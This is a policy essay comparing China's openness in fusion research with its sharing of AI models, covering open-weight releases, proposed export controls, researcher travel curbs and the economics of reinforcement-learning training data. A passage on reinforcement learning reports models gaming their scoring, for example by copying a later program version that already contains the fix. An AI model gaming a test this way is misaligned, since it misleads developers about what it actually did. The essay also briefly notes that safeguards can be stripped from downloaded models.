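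In magnetic fusion, the United States has lately been less open than China. This is evidence against the assumption that China is always the more secretive of the two. But China also has selfish reasons to be open. Foreign scientists bring skills and ideas, and many are frustrated by ITER's delays and by cuts to American research. Abigail Remler, formerly of the Special Competitive Studies Project, thinks China could become a top destination for fusion scientists. If so, openness would help China stay ahead.

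### The laser site near Mianyang

China has not been equally open about all fusion research. It has been building an enormous X-shaped laser facility outside Mianyang, in Sichuan province. Few people abroad knew about it until around the start of 2025, after researchers had spotted it in satellite images. Its experimental chamber is reportedly 50% larger than Livermore's.

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, runs its laser fusion research. *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence* (Goodrich, 2025) quotes a 2024 Chinese physics review that gives the near- and medium-term purpose of such research as simulating nuclear explosions in the laboratory. China is enlarging its nuclear arsenal while observing a ban on test explosions, and laser fusion experiments would let it study warheads without detonating one. Goodrich, a fellow at a University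 of California institute, favours a stronger American fusion programme, but Chinese documents and Lashanlo's account support his main point about the weapons laboratory.

The secrecy isn't complete. Chinese scientific papers, a patent application and reports from the laser industry all contain clues about the site, and the academy has announced a smaller, more commercial laser facility in Chengdu. The United States has mixed motives too. It funds its laser fusion mainly from the nuclear weapons budget, which provided $683 million in 2025. But Livermore celebrated its 2022 result publicly, and scientists at the Chinese academy were paying attention. One of them, Zheng Wanguo, said in early 2023 that China should make laser fusion its main approach, and the building near Mianyang was up within a year and a half.

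In the same years that the Chinese government invited foreigners to its magnetic fusion machines, it built a giant laser without announcing it. This contrast is more informative than the Hefei declaration. The clearest difference between the two projects is that the laser is useful for nuclear weapons. If Beijing treats AI in the same way, its openness will depend on whether it sees a particular AI system as science or as a weapon.

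### Is AI more like a tokamak or a weapons laser?

A frontier AI model can be both a civilian and a military technology. Magnetic fusion has some military uses, since a fusion plant could make tritium for warheads and its neutrons could produce plutonium, but a physicist who visits EAST to study plasma learns little about either. An AI model that is good at repairing software, however, is usually also good at breaking into it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese military already seeks commercial models for cyber exercises. If a Chinese company were the first to build a model with a large advantage in hacking, Beijing would have much the same reason for secrecy as it had at Mianyang.

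Fusion is also much further from the market than AI. In 1971 an American physicist predicted that fusion power would be economical by 1990. Most fusion companies now expect a viable power plant by 2035, and the Chinese state company that runs HL-3 is aiming for commercial use by 2050. A country that shares fusion results today therefore gives up almost no sales. AI companies already have paying customers, and a rival that learned how a company's best model worked could start taking its customers within months.

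Fusion knowledge is hard to use without the right industry, which many countries lack. In 2024 scientists at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded American fusion company, published papers on the huge magnets for their new tokamak. The next summer a Shanghai start-up called Energy Singularity published a paper on a very similar magnet. Dennis Whyte, one of Commonwealth's founders, said that finding the suppliers and skills to build and test such a magnet so quickly took real ability.

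This makes sharing safer for China than for most countries. Goodrich warned in the New York Times report that the United States might find a workable design first, but China might build it at scale sooner. Materials could add to China's advantage, because future fusion plants will need large amounts of lithium-6, a rare form of lithium used to make tritium. Only China and Russia currently produce lithium-6, according to figures Lashanlo cites. China can therefore publish a great deal of plasma physics and still keep much of what a competitor would need to build power stations.

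AI is different because a trained model is a set of computer files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can use the model without recreating the facilities used to train it. Publishing a frontier model would therefore give rivals far more than letting them use a tokamak for a few weeks. A leading country might still publish one for commercial or political reasons, but it couldn't count on its factories to protect its advantage in that model.

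Cost is a stronger point in favour of the comparison. Every country that helps pay for one enormous fusion experiment can use its results, which is why rivals have stayed in ITER through long delays and serious political conflicts. Training frontier AI is expensive too, but companies do it to win customers from one another, so sharing a model would defeat much of the purpose. The comparison works better for AI research that nobody expects to sell, such as some work on preventing accidents.

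China's long cooperation on EAST and in ITER began when it was behind. The evidence of openness from a stronger China is mainly two or three years of visits to HL-3 and EAST, plus promises about BEST. This record is encouraging but short, and during that period none of these machines gave China anything close to a decisive advantage.

Europeans are planning experiments on BEST, a Chinese fusion reactor, but their governments don't seem to think that this cooperation should extend to AI. Since the start of 2026, the European Union has barred Chinese institutions from applying for money for AI, chip and quantum projects under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, though they can still join projects on climate and farming. TechRider's *Colaborarea științifică UE-China este tot mai încordată*, a Romanian summary of a Nature article, reports that EU documents cite unwanted transfers of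 intellectual property and China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, called the restrictions excessive because companies steal more intellectual property than academic researchers do. The EU's decision reflects European fears and doesn't settle whether China would share AI.

### What happens when fusion becomes a business

Even in magnetic fusion, China may become less open as the technology gets closer to making money. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government and private investors put $2.1 billion into a new state-owned company, China Fusion Energy, which now manages the institute that runs HL-3. Another state-backed company, Neo Fusion, leads the construction of BEST. China's state nuclear corporation has described fusion as the "main racetrack" of future technological competition among the great powers.

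China officially plans to move quickly from fusion research to engineering. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026), BEST should generate some electricity by about 2030, and Hefei will get a "Fusion City" that combines laboratories with factories. At that point the most valuable knowledge will be how to make cheap, durable parts, and companies everywhere tend to guard that sort of knowledge.

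China Fusion Energy still talks about sharing. At the Vienna event it proposed a worldwide programme in which fusion organisations would buy parts together, agree on common standards and share risks. Smaller countries could benefit, and organisations from Thailand and Kazakhstan have already joined a Chinese fusion consortium. But common standards and joint purchasing would also help the country with the biggest suppliers. China came to dominate solar panels and batteries by controlling supply chains, producing at scale and cutting costs. It could do the same in fusion and still welcome customers, while access might get worse for competitors.

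The same pressure is growing elsewhere. The European Commission has published its first fusion strategy, which aims for commercial use by 2034 (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities*). Most new American experiments belong to private companies. Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, an American trade group, doesn't yet see countries dividing into blocs. The joint plan for BEST will be a useful test, because if the machine works, we'll find out whether the Europeans get detailed engineering data or only the physics results.

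Fusion is good evidence that Beijing can work with foreigners for decades and let them use some of its best machines. It has done so where the research was expensive, far from commercial use and of little use in weapons. Frontier AI is also expensive, but companies already sell it and armed forces already want it. The fusion record therefore gives little reason to expect China to share an AI system that put it well ahead in hacking or war, though it does make cooperation on less sensitive research more believable. The many Chinese models that anyone can already download are more direct evidence about AI sharing than the fusion work in Hefei.

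## How openly has China shared its AI?

Chinese companies have regularly published the weights of some of their best AI models since January 2025, while the leading American companies have kept their best models closed. But the Chinese companies have done so while trailing the American ones, and since spring 2026 the Chinese government has tightened its control over AI technology and the people who develop it.

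### What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight release includes the model's parameters (its weights), the code needed to run the model, and often a technical report on its design and training. A company can use these to train the model further on its own documents and, if the licence allows, to sell products based on it.

An outside developer usually can't rebuild a Chinese model from scratch. Chinese companies mostly withhold the training data, the software that prepares it, and the training code, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Developers everywhere also publish few of their failed experiments, though a list of them could save a competitor months of work.

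The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, doesn't count an AI model as open source if only its weights are open. It also requires the code and information about the training data, as Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) explains. Chinese officials and companies still call open-weight models "open source". Even *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, acknowledges that for AI the term mainly means open weights.

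### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published

DeepSeek shared an unusual amount about R1. It released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the work with almost no conditions. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. The accompanying paper explained how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had taught a model to reason, and described two methods that DeepSeek had tried without success. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code, and about a week after R1's release Hugging Face started a public project to recreate them.

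DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and also comes with a permissive licence. On some tests it costs about four cents per task, less than a fortieth of what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs, according to Blaze Media. Other developers have built large projects on DeepSeek's models. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, with some money from a government programme. People who examined its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

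Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as an online service, then published the weights on 27 July. It also released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot said developers could run and adapt the model for internal research or to make products for end users. Those terms sound narrower than the MIT licence, which allows any use. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* reports that Cursor, an American coding start-up valued at $29.3 billion, revealed in March that it had partly built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5.

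Z.ai has been less consistent. In June it published GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, under a permissive licence, and outsiders quickly began using it. Hugging Face, for example, used it to investigate a break-in it had suffered. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations, and it offered GLM-5-Turbo, another model in the series, only as a closed product.

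### How many people use Chinese models

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Stanford researchers cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. By July 2026, the Chinese share over the previous year had reached 41%, according to the state news agency Xinhua, which cited Hugging Face's data. The two counts may use different methods. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one automated system can fetch the same files many times.

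Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so adaptations are a better sign of real use. The Stanford researchers found that 63% of the new fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose) on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese model. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and a model partly funded by the Japanese government both use Alibaba's Qwen. A partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that among companies seeking its money and using open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. That estimate doesn't cover all American start-ups, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

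Seven of the top ten models on OpenRouter in the third week of November 2026 were Chinese, and they handled 89% of the top ten's traffic. DeepSeek alone handled more than half, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. OpenRouter's customers pay someone else to run the model, so these numbers reflect low prices at least as much as openness.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

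A company that is behind struggles to persuade foreigners to pay for its model, especially if they don't trust it with their data. If it publishes the weights, they can try the model for free and keep their data on their own computers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argues that Chinese companies gained trust and worldwide adoption this way but gave up revenue. Competition then pushed others to follow. The head of Baidu, China's largest search company, had championed closed models, but Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

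Openness also helps companies that are short of chips. A developer has to divide its chips between training the next model and serving customers of the current one. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Once it published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) describes this as turning other companies' compute into a competitive advantage. Moonshot may earn little from those users, but it didn't have the capacity to serve them itself.

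The Chinese government likes the prestige that open models bring. Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, adds that cheap open models let Beijing retaliate against American chip controls by undercutting the prices of American AI companies (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which gives China a way to spread its AI abroad. Communist Party outlets have begun to describe China's whole path of development as "open-source".

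ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says some researchers are real idealists about sharing, and Thorbecke points out that Chinese programmers have long relied on openly shared code. GitHub, the main American site for sharing it, is one of the few big Western sites that people in China can still reach. Idealism probably affects what individual companies do, but they still have to pay for chips, and researchers don't decide what China may export.

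### The case against open release, and the reply

Releasing powerful AI openly could itself be dangerous. Anthropic argues that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't take the weights back. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Both companies sell closed models and lose business to open ones, but users can in fact remove an open model's safeguards.

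Defenders of open release reply that outsiders can examine an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one. CAISI, for example, found weaknesses in GLM-5.2 that Z.ai hadn't reported. Researchers can also look inside the model for the mechanisms behind its behaviour, although they can't fully trace where that behaviour came from without the training data.

A company could allow much of this scrutiny by giving the weights to vetted testers instead of publishing them. But customers would still depend on a few companies, and ending that dependence is the other main benefit of publishing weights. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or falls out with the hospital's government. Xinhua makes a broader version of this argument, contrasting Chinese openness with an "oligopoly" of Western companies.

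But a downloaded model soon falls behind the frontier, and users have no guarantee of getting the next release. If China stopped releasing open weights, a country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but it could still fall behind. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses' uncertainty about future releases.

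The benefits of open release to users and researchers probably outweigh the extra risk when a model is well behind the frontier in hacking and biology. The balance changes for the first model with a dangerous new ability, and that model would be more likely to be Chinese if China led.

### Companies that have started to close

In April 2026 Alibaba offered two new models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, only through its own cloud service. ChinaTalk attributed this to money, because Chinese AI companies raise far less than American ones and free downloads don't pay for training. The article also mentions two globally competitive Chinese video generators that are closed, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. Companies have less need to give away a product that can already compete with the best.

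In May, Anthropic wrote, prematurely, that Chinese companies seemed to be abandoning openness and keeping their best models proprietary. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and in August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would be a first for its top line of models. Tencent published a preview of its Hy4 model under a permissive licence and said it would also release the weights of the final version.

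Then in November Alibaba launched a preview of Qwen4-Max as a subscription product, with no announced plan to publish the weights, according to OhmyNews. It could still release them later. In the same month, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies have not generally retreated from openness yet, but Alibaba's changes of course suggest that it decides whether to open each model on business grounds.

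### New limits on technology and people

The government is taking more control of that decision. In early July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). About ten days later, Xi Jinping publicly called for openness and sharing. Webster warns against reading that as a promise, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

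On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. They would ban the export of six and require licences for 17. A large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
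- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

The first condition had no immediate effect. As of 20 October, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. The third condition matters most if China takes the lead, because any world-leading model would meet it by definition.

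AI technology that meets a condition for restriction could still be released. The ministry promised automatic licences, granted almost as soon as a company applies, for publishing AI technology as open source. It wouldn't restrict anything already public. Companies could also let foreigners use a restricted model through a website or app without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company that wants to avoid paperwork would then find it simplest to keep its model closed and sell access.

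Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, warned in mid-November that the proposal was still a draft and that companies shouldn't yet count on its exemptions. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. A state broadcaster's social media account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*).

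So far, officials have let large models through. In late November, People's Daily praised Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open-source model in the world, which puts it well above the proposed two-trillion limit. But the same export list has given China leverage over rare earths and battery materials. Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so.

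The United States issued a similar rule in January 2025, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations to control exports of model weights. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. China's ministry said its proposal followed international practice.

Beijing is more restrictive with people. By May 2026 it had begun requiring some leading AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (The Straits Times). *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some of them. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are affected. Separate rules that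 took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a threat to the security of China's technology (*China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation. These measures protect knowledge that an open-weight release leaves out, such as which experiments failed and how to prepare the data. Experienced researchers have this knowledge, and a foreign company could use it to build its next model. China now shares many of its finished models, but it has become more protective of the expertise needed to make them.

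### What would happen if China took the lead

American AI companies became more secretive as their models became more valuable. In 2019 OpenAI published the full weights of its language model GPT-2, after a nine-month delay over fears of misuse. A year later it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through its own service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it wouldn't disclose the model's size, citing competition and safety. Meanwhile Meta, which was behind OpenAI, was publishing the weights of its Llama models.

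Chinese companies would also be tempted to keep their best model private if it led the world. They would no longer have to give it away to get attention, and publishing it would hand their main advantage to American competitors with far more chips. They would still have some reasons to be open, since they might lack the compute to serve everyone and Beijing would still want goodwill from poorer countries. But they could meet both needs by publishing their previous model and selling access to the newest one.

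The government could pay companies to keep publishing their best work, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would spend the billions needed. Banning publication would be easier. Webster thinks a threat of cyberattacks on China might trigger a crackdown. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to trigger one, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the largest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Officials evidently considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 safe enough to release, but all three were behind the best American models.

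China might be less open with a model that led the world in hacking. The October draft would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require licences for some technology that finds software flaws. Beijing could use those provisions to hold back a model with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, even if it let companies keep publishing weaker ones. The West could therefore receive good Chinese models for years without getting the one most important to its security.

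## Does having more data decide who leads when AI learns by reinforcement?

China would have to build a world-leading model before it could withhold one, and people often expect it to build one because it has so much data. Many of its 1.4 billion people shop, pay and chat through a few large apps, and its government collects a great deal of information about them. If AI learns from data, the country with the most data should eventually have the best AI.

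This reasoning dates from an earlier kind of AI. The leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces most of its own training material. They still need data from people, but of a different kind, and American companies currently have better access to most of it.

### A claim from 2018

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, made the claim famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He wrote that data was the new oil and "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Lee's firm invested in Chinese AI start-ups, so he had a reason to be optimistic about them. But his claim was reasonable for the AI of 2018, when companies built a separate system for each job, such as recognising faces or approving loans, and more labelled examples usually made the system better.

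Even then, some researchers doubted that China's data gave it a general advantage. In 2019 Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, compared the two countries on five aspects of data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* He judged them equal in quantity, with China ahead in access and in depth, meaning how much of each person's life the data covers, and the United States ahead in quality and diversity. China's data was less diverse partly because almost all the billion users of WeChat, its main messaging app, were Chinese, and a system trained only on Chinese faces may not recognise other people's. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, added that the supposed Chinese advantage had become a bad argument against privacy laws in the United States.

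CSET quoted Lee's line to dispute it. Its researchers argued that data is useful only for particular applications, so adding up everything a country collects is misleading. Records of what people buy, for example, don't help a drone recognise a tank. A country gets a head start in an application when it is first to clean and label the data for it. They also suggested that newer methods might make huge collections of real-world data less important.

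Chatbots then changed which data was useful, because pre-training them takes enormous amounts of varied text. Qian points out that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. The big Chinese apps also stop outsiders from copying their users' posts, and Chinese companies have little reason to exchange data with one another. Chinese models are therefore trained mostly on the same Western internet as American models.

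### How a model learns from its own attempts

To make a model better at repairing faulty programs, a developer can give it a faulty program, have it attempt several repairs, and score each one by running tests that the repaired program should pass. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones.

In one common method, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, each attempt gets a weight that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it:

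weight = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Each success counts for more than each failure because successes were rarer.

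If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every weight is zero. The developer has spent the compute and the model has learned nothing. So a task is useful only while the model solves it some of the time. If the model has a probability p of succeeding on each of n attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is only 15% in eight attempts, but 73% in 64.

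For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use reinforcement learning tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solved at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it. Tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves, and developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

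The attempts require no human writing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, and the model makes 64 attempts at each and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 12.8 billion tokens. If people wrote 1,000 tokens of instructions for each task, they supplied ten million tokens, less than a thousandth as much. A country's ability to generate the model's tokens depends on its supply of chips rather than the size of its population.

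ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of the trade in training environments, cites a study in which generating the model's attempts at tasks took more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. This work depends heavily on fast memory, and Chinese AI chips fall further short on fast memory than on computing speed. Reinforcement learning therefore puts the most strain on one of the weakest parts of China's chip supply.

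Reliable scoring is scarce too, because models often find ways to score well without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that resistance to this kind of cheating was a task's most important quality. Achieving it takes many rounds of testing.

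### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero shows how far a system can get without any human data. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, built by the British company DeepMind, was trained on millions of moves by human experts and in 2016 beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it began with random moves and played about five million games against itself. Within days it was better than any human, and it beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. China has far more Go players than Britain, but records of their games would not have helped build AlphaGo Zero.

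Go is unusually well suited to this. A computer can play a whole game in moments, and the rules always determine who won. Because the program played against a copy of itself, the difficulty also stayed about right as it improved.

Companies started with mathematics and programming because these fields come closest to meeting these conditions, since a computer can often check an answer or run a test. But no rule decides whether a legal letter is persuasive or a patient got the right advice, and a computer can't simulate a client's reaction as exactly as it can simulate a board game. In such fields, people have to supply realistic tasks and a standard for judging the results.

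A language model also needs to train on human text before reinforcement learning can start. Without this pre-training, a model asked to draft a contract would write gibberish on every attempt, score zero each time, and learn nothing.

### How much of training has changed

OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 shows how much post-training can achieve. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, then, OpenAI's flagship models improved because of post-training. Qian cites another estimate from SemiAnalysis, the AI and chip research company where Kourabi and Patel work. It estimated that in early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 67% of their compute for pre-training and about 5% for post-training. For late 2026, it projected 7% for pre-training and 55% for post-training.

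Chinese developers seem to have made this change later. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. But a low share doesn't prove that a company is behind, since they also thought Google had used less than 5% for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a very good model.

The percentages also measure different things. The estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic is a share of their compute, while the one for Qwen compares two stages of training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* further complicates the comparison. It reports that OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax use most of their research compute for experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. These figures are good evidence that reinforcement learning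 has become much more important, but they don't show exactly how far each country has shifted toward it.

Part of China's delay may be a choice. A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier tend to prefer training on worked examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running. These companies can also get good examples cheaply by distilling a stronger model.

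### Buying tasks from experts

Coding tasks from public GitHub projects give neither country a lead, because anyone in either can collect them. Programmers have already created a great many of these tasks unintentionally. When someone fixes a fault in a project, GitHub keeps the program from before and after the repair, often with tests that tell the two apart. One research project, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 such changes and kept 21,336 (under 5%) as tasks. In each of these, at least one test failed before the repair and every failed test passed afterwards, and a few other conditions were met. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel.

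To train a model to do office work, developers buy working copies of programs such as Excel or the workplace messaging service Slack for it to practise in. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of Slack about $300,000. Experts then write tasks and marking schemes. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a set of tests for which the American company Mercor hired 256 professionals, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. They spent five to ten days building imaginary firms with internal files.

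Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so the 10,000 tasks in the earlier example would cost $2 million to $20 million. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each one, or $24 million in all. Mechanize stands to gain if developers pay for quality, but its argument is sound, because a company that saves $1,000 by buying a bad task may waste more than twice as much on attempts that teach the model nothing.

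By September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, according to a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. The leading companies spend far more on chips. OpenAI, for example, was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

American companies dominate this market. Dagher cites an industry count, without saying who did it, in which four of them hold more than 75% of the market. He wants Washington to stop their sales to Chinese developers. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached about $1 billion by spring 2026 and that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, more than half of its revenue would go to the people who write and check the material.

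China has many people who do a simpler version of this work. It had 95,000 data annotators across seven official bases at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Global Times' *China’s data annotation industry highlights how employment evolves with tech advancement*. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, describes labelling centres in inland valleys, in communities built to resettle people under anti-poverty campaigns. Workers there sort and tag images, sound and text. This is useful for teaching a car to recognise obstacles, but most of these workers couldn't write a legal problem that a frontier model barely fails.

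Chinese companies are hiring more trainers with professional expertise, according to a man in the industry, who told China Daily (2025) that "the competition is no longer about who has the most data." In June 2026 the National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, called for experts to do more to prepare data for reinforcement learning, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance now run platforms that recruit teachers, engineers and other professionals. ByteDance claims to have more than 50,000 experts on its platform, according to Báo Mới's *Lao động Trung Quốc huấn luyện AI cách thay thế mình*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by Rest of World.

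The experts upload material from their own jobs and set problems that the AI can't yet solve. One of them is an architect in Shenzhen who has designed stadiums and hospitals and lost half her income when building work became scarce. In the evenings, she teaches an AI system to write construction proposals. A task can take several hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74), but the platform can reject the work and pay nothing.

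Cheap professional labor could become an advantage for China, since experts' time makes up much of the cost of a task. But one founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Low pay and the risk of earning nothing also give contributors a reason to rush or to have a chatbot do the work.

For now, China's data industry seems well behind. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and wrote about it in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. They told him that the data on sale in China was of relatively poor quality and that it was often better to build environments themselves, which took up a good deal of their researchers' time. Everyone wanted more Nvidia chips. Lambert ranks data quality second only to compute in deciding how competitive a model will be, according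 to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian report on an investigation by Forbes.

Chinese state media describe the difference similarly. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* credits American companies with expert-level data and Chinese ones with cheap, large-scale labelling. The newspaper was arguing that the two countries should keep trading, so it had a reason to present their strengths as complementary, but no reason to exaggerate America's.

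### Second-hand tasks

Chinese developers can make up for much of this weakness by buying from American firms. ChinaTalk found at least nine that sell to them. Forbes reports that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though this includes services other than training environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor earned only about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, while a smaller company, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual revenue there. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

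These purchases probably matter. Kourabi and Patel believe environments from Surge, another large American supplier, played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They don't show how they reached that view, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai has published a comparison of its model trained with and without the environments.

American developers can pay for exclusive use of data, which costs four to five times as much, but the exclusivity may not last long. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes a typical deal, citing people in the industry who spoke off the record. A leading American company pays about $10 million for a set of premium data that the seller can't resell for one or two months. After that, Chinese companies can buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million.

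Buying second-hand tasks helps China to follow closely, but it would help much less if China were in front. A task that was at the right difficulty for the best American model last spring may be about right for a Chinese model this autumn. An American company has also already paid to find the task's faults, so the Chinese buyer wastes fewer attempts. But a company that wanted to overtake the leader would need tasks that the leader's model couldn't yet do, and nobody would have tested those for it.

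Tasks can also be stolen. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, and the data was allegedly offered for sale at $1 million. It isn't clear how much of it was finished training material. If it included a substantial share of Mercor's projects, a buyer could have got them for less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

### Records of real work

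A company can also turn ordinary work into training data. On 22 April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse clicks, typing and screens to train AI agents, according to Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market*. Meta's programme suggests that weak privacy protection gives China less of an advantage in this kind of data than people often expect, at least where an employer can monitor its own staff.

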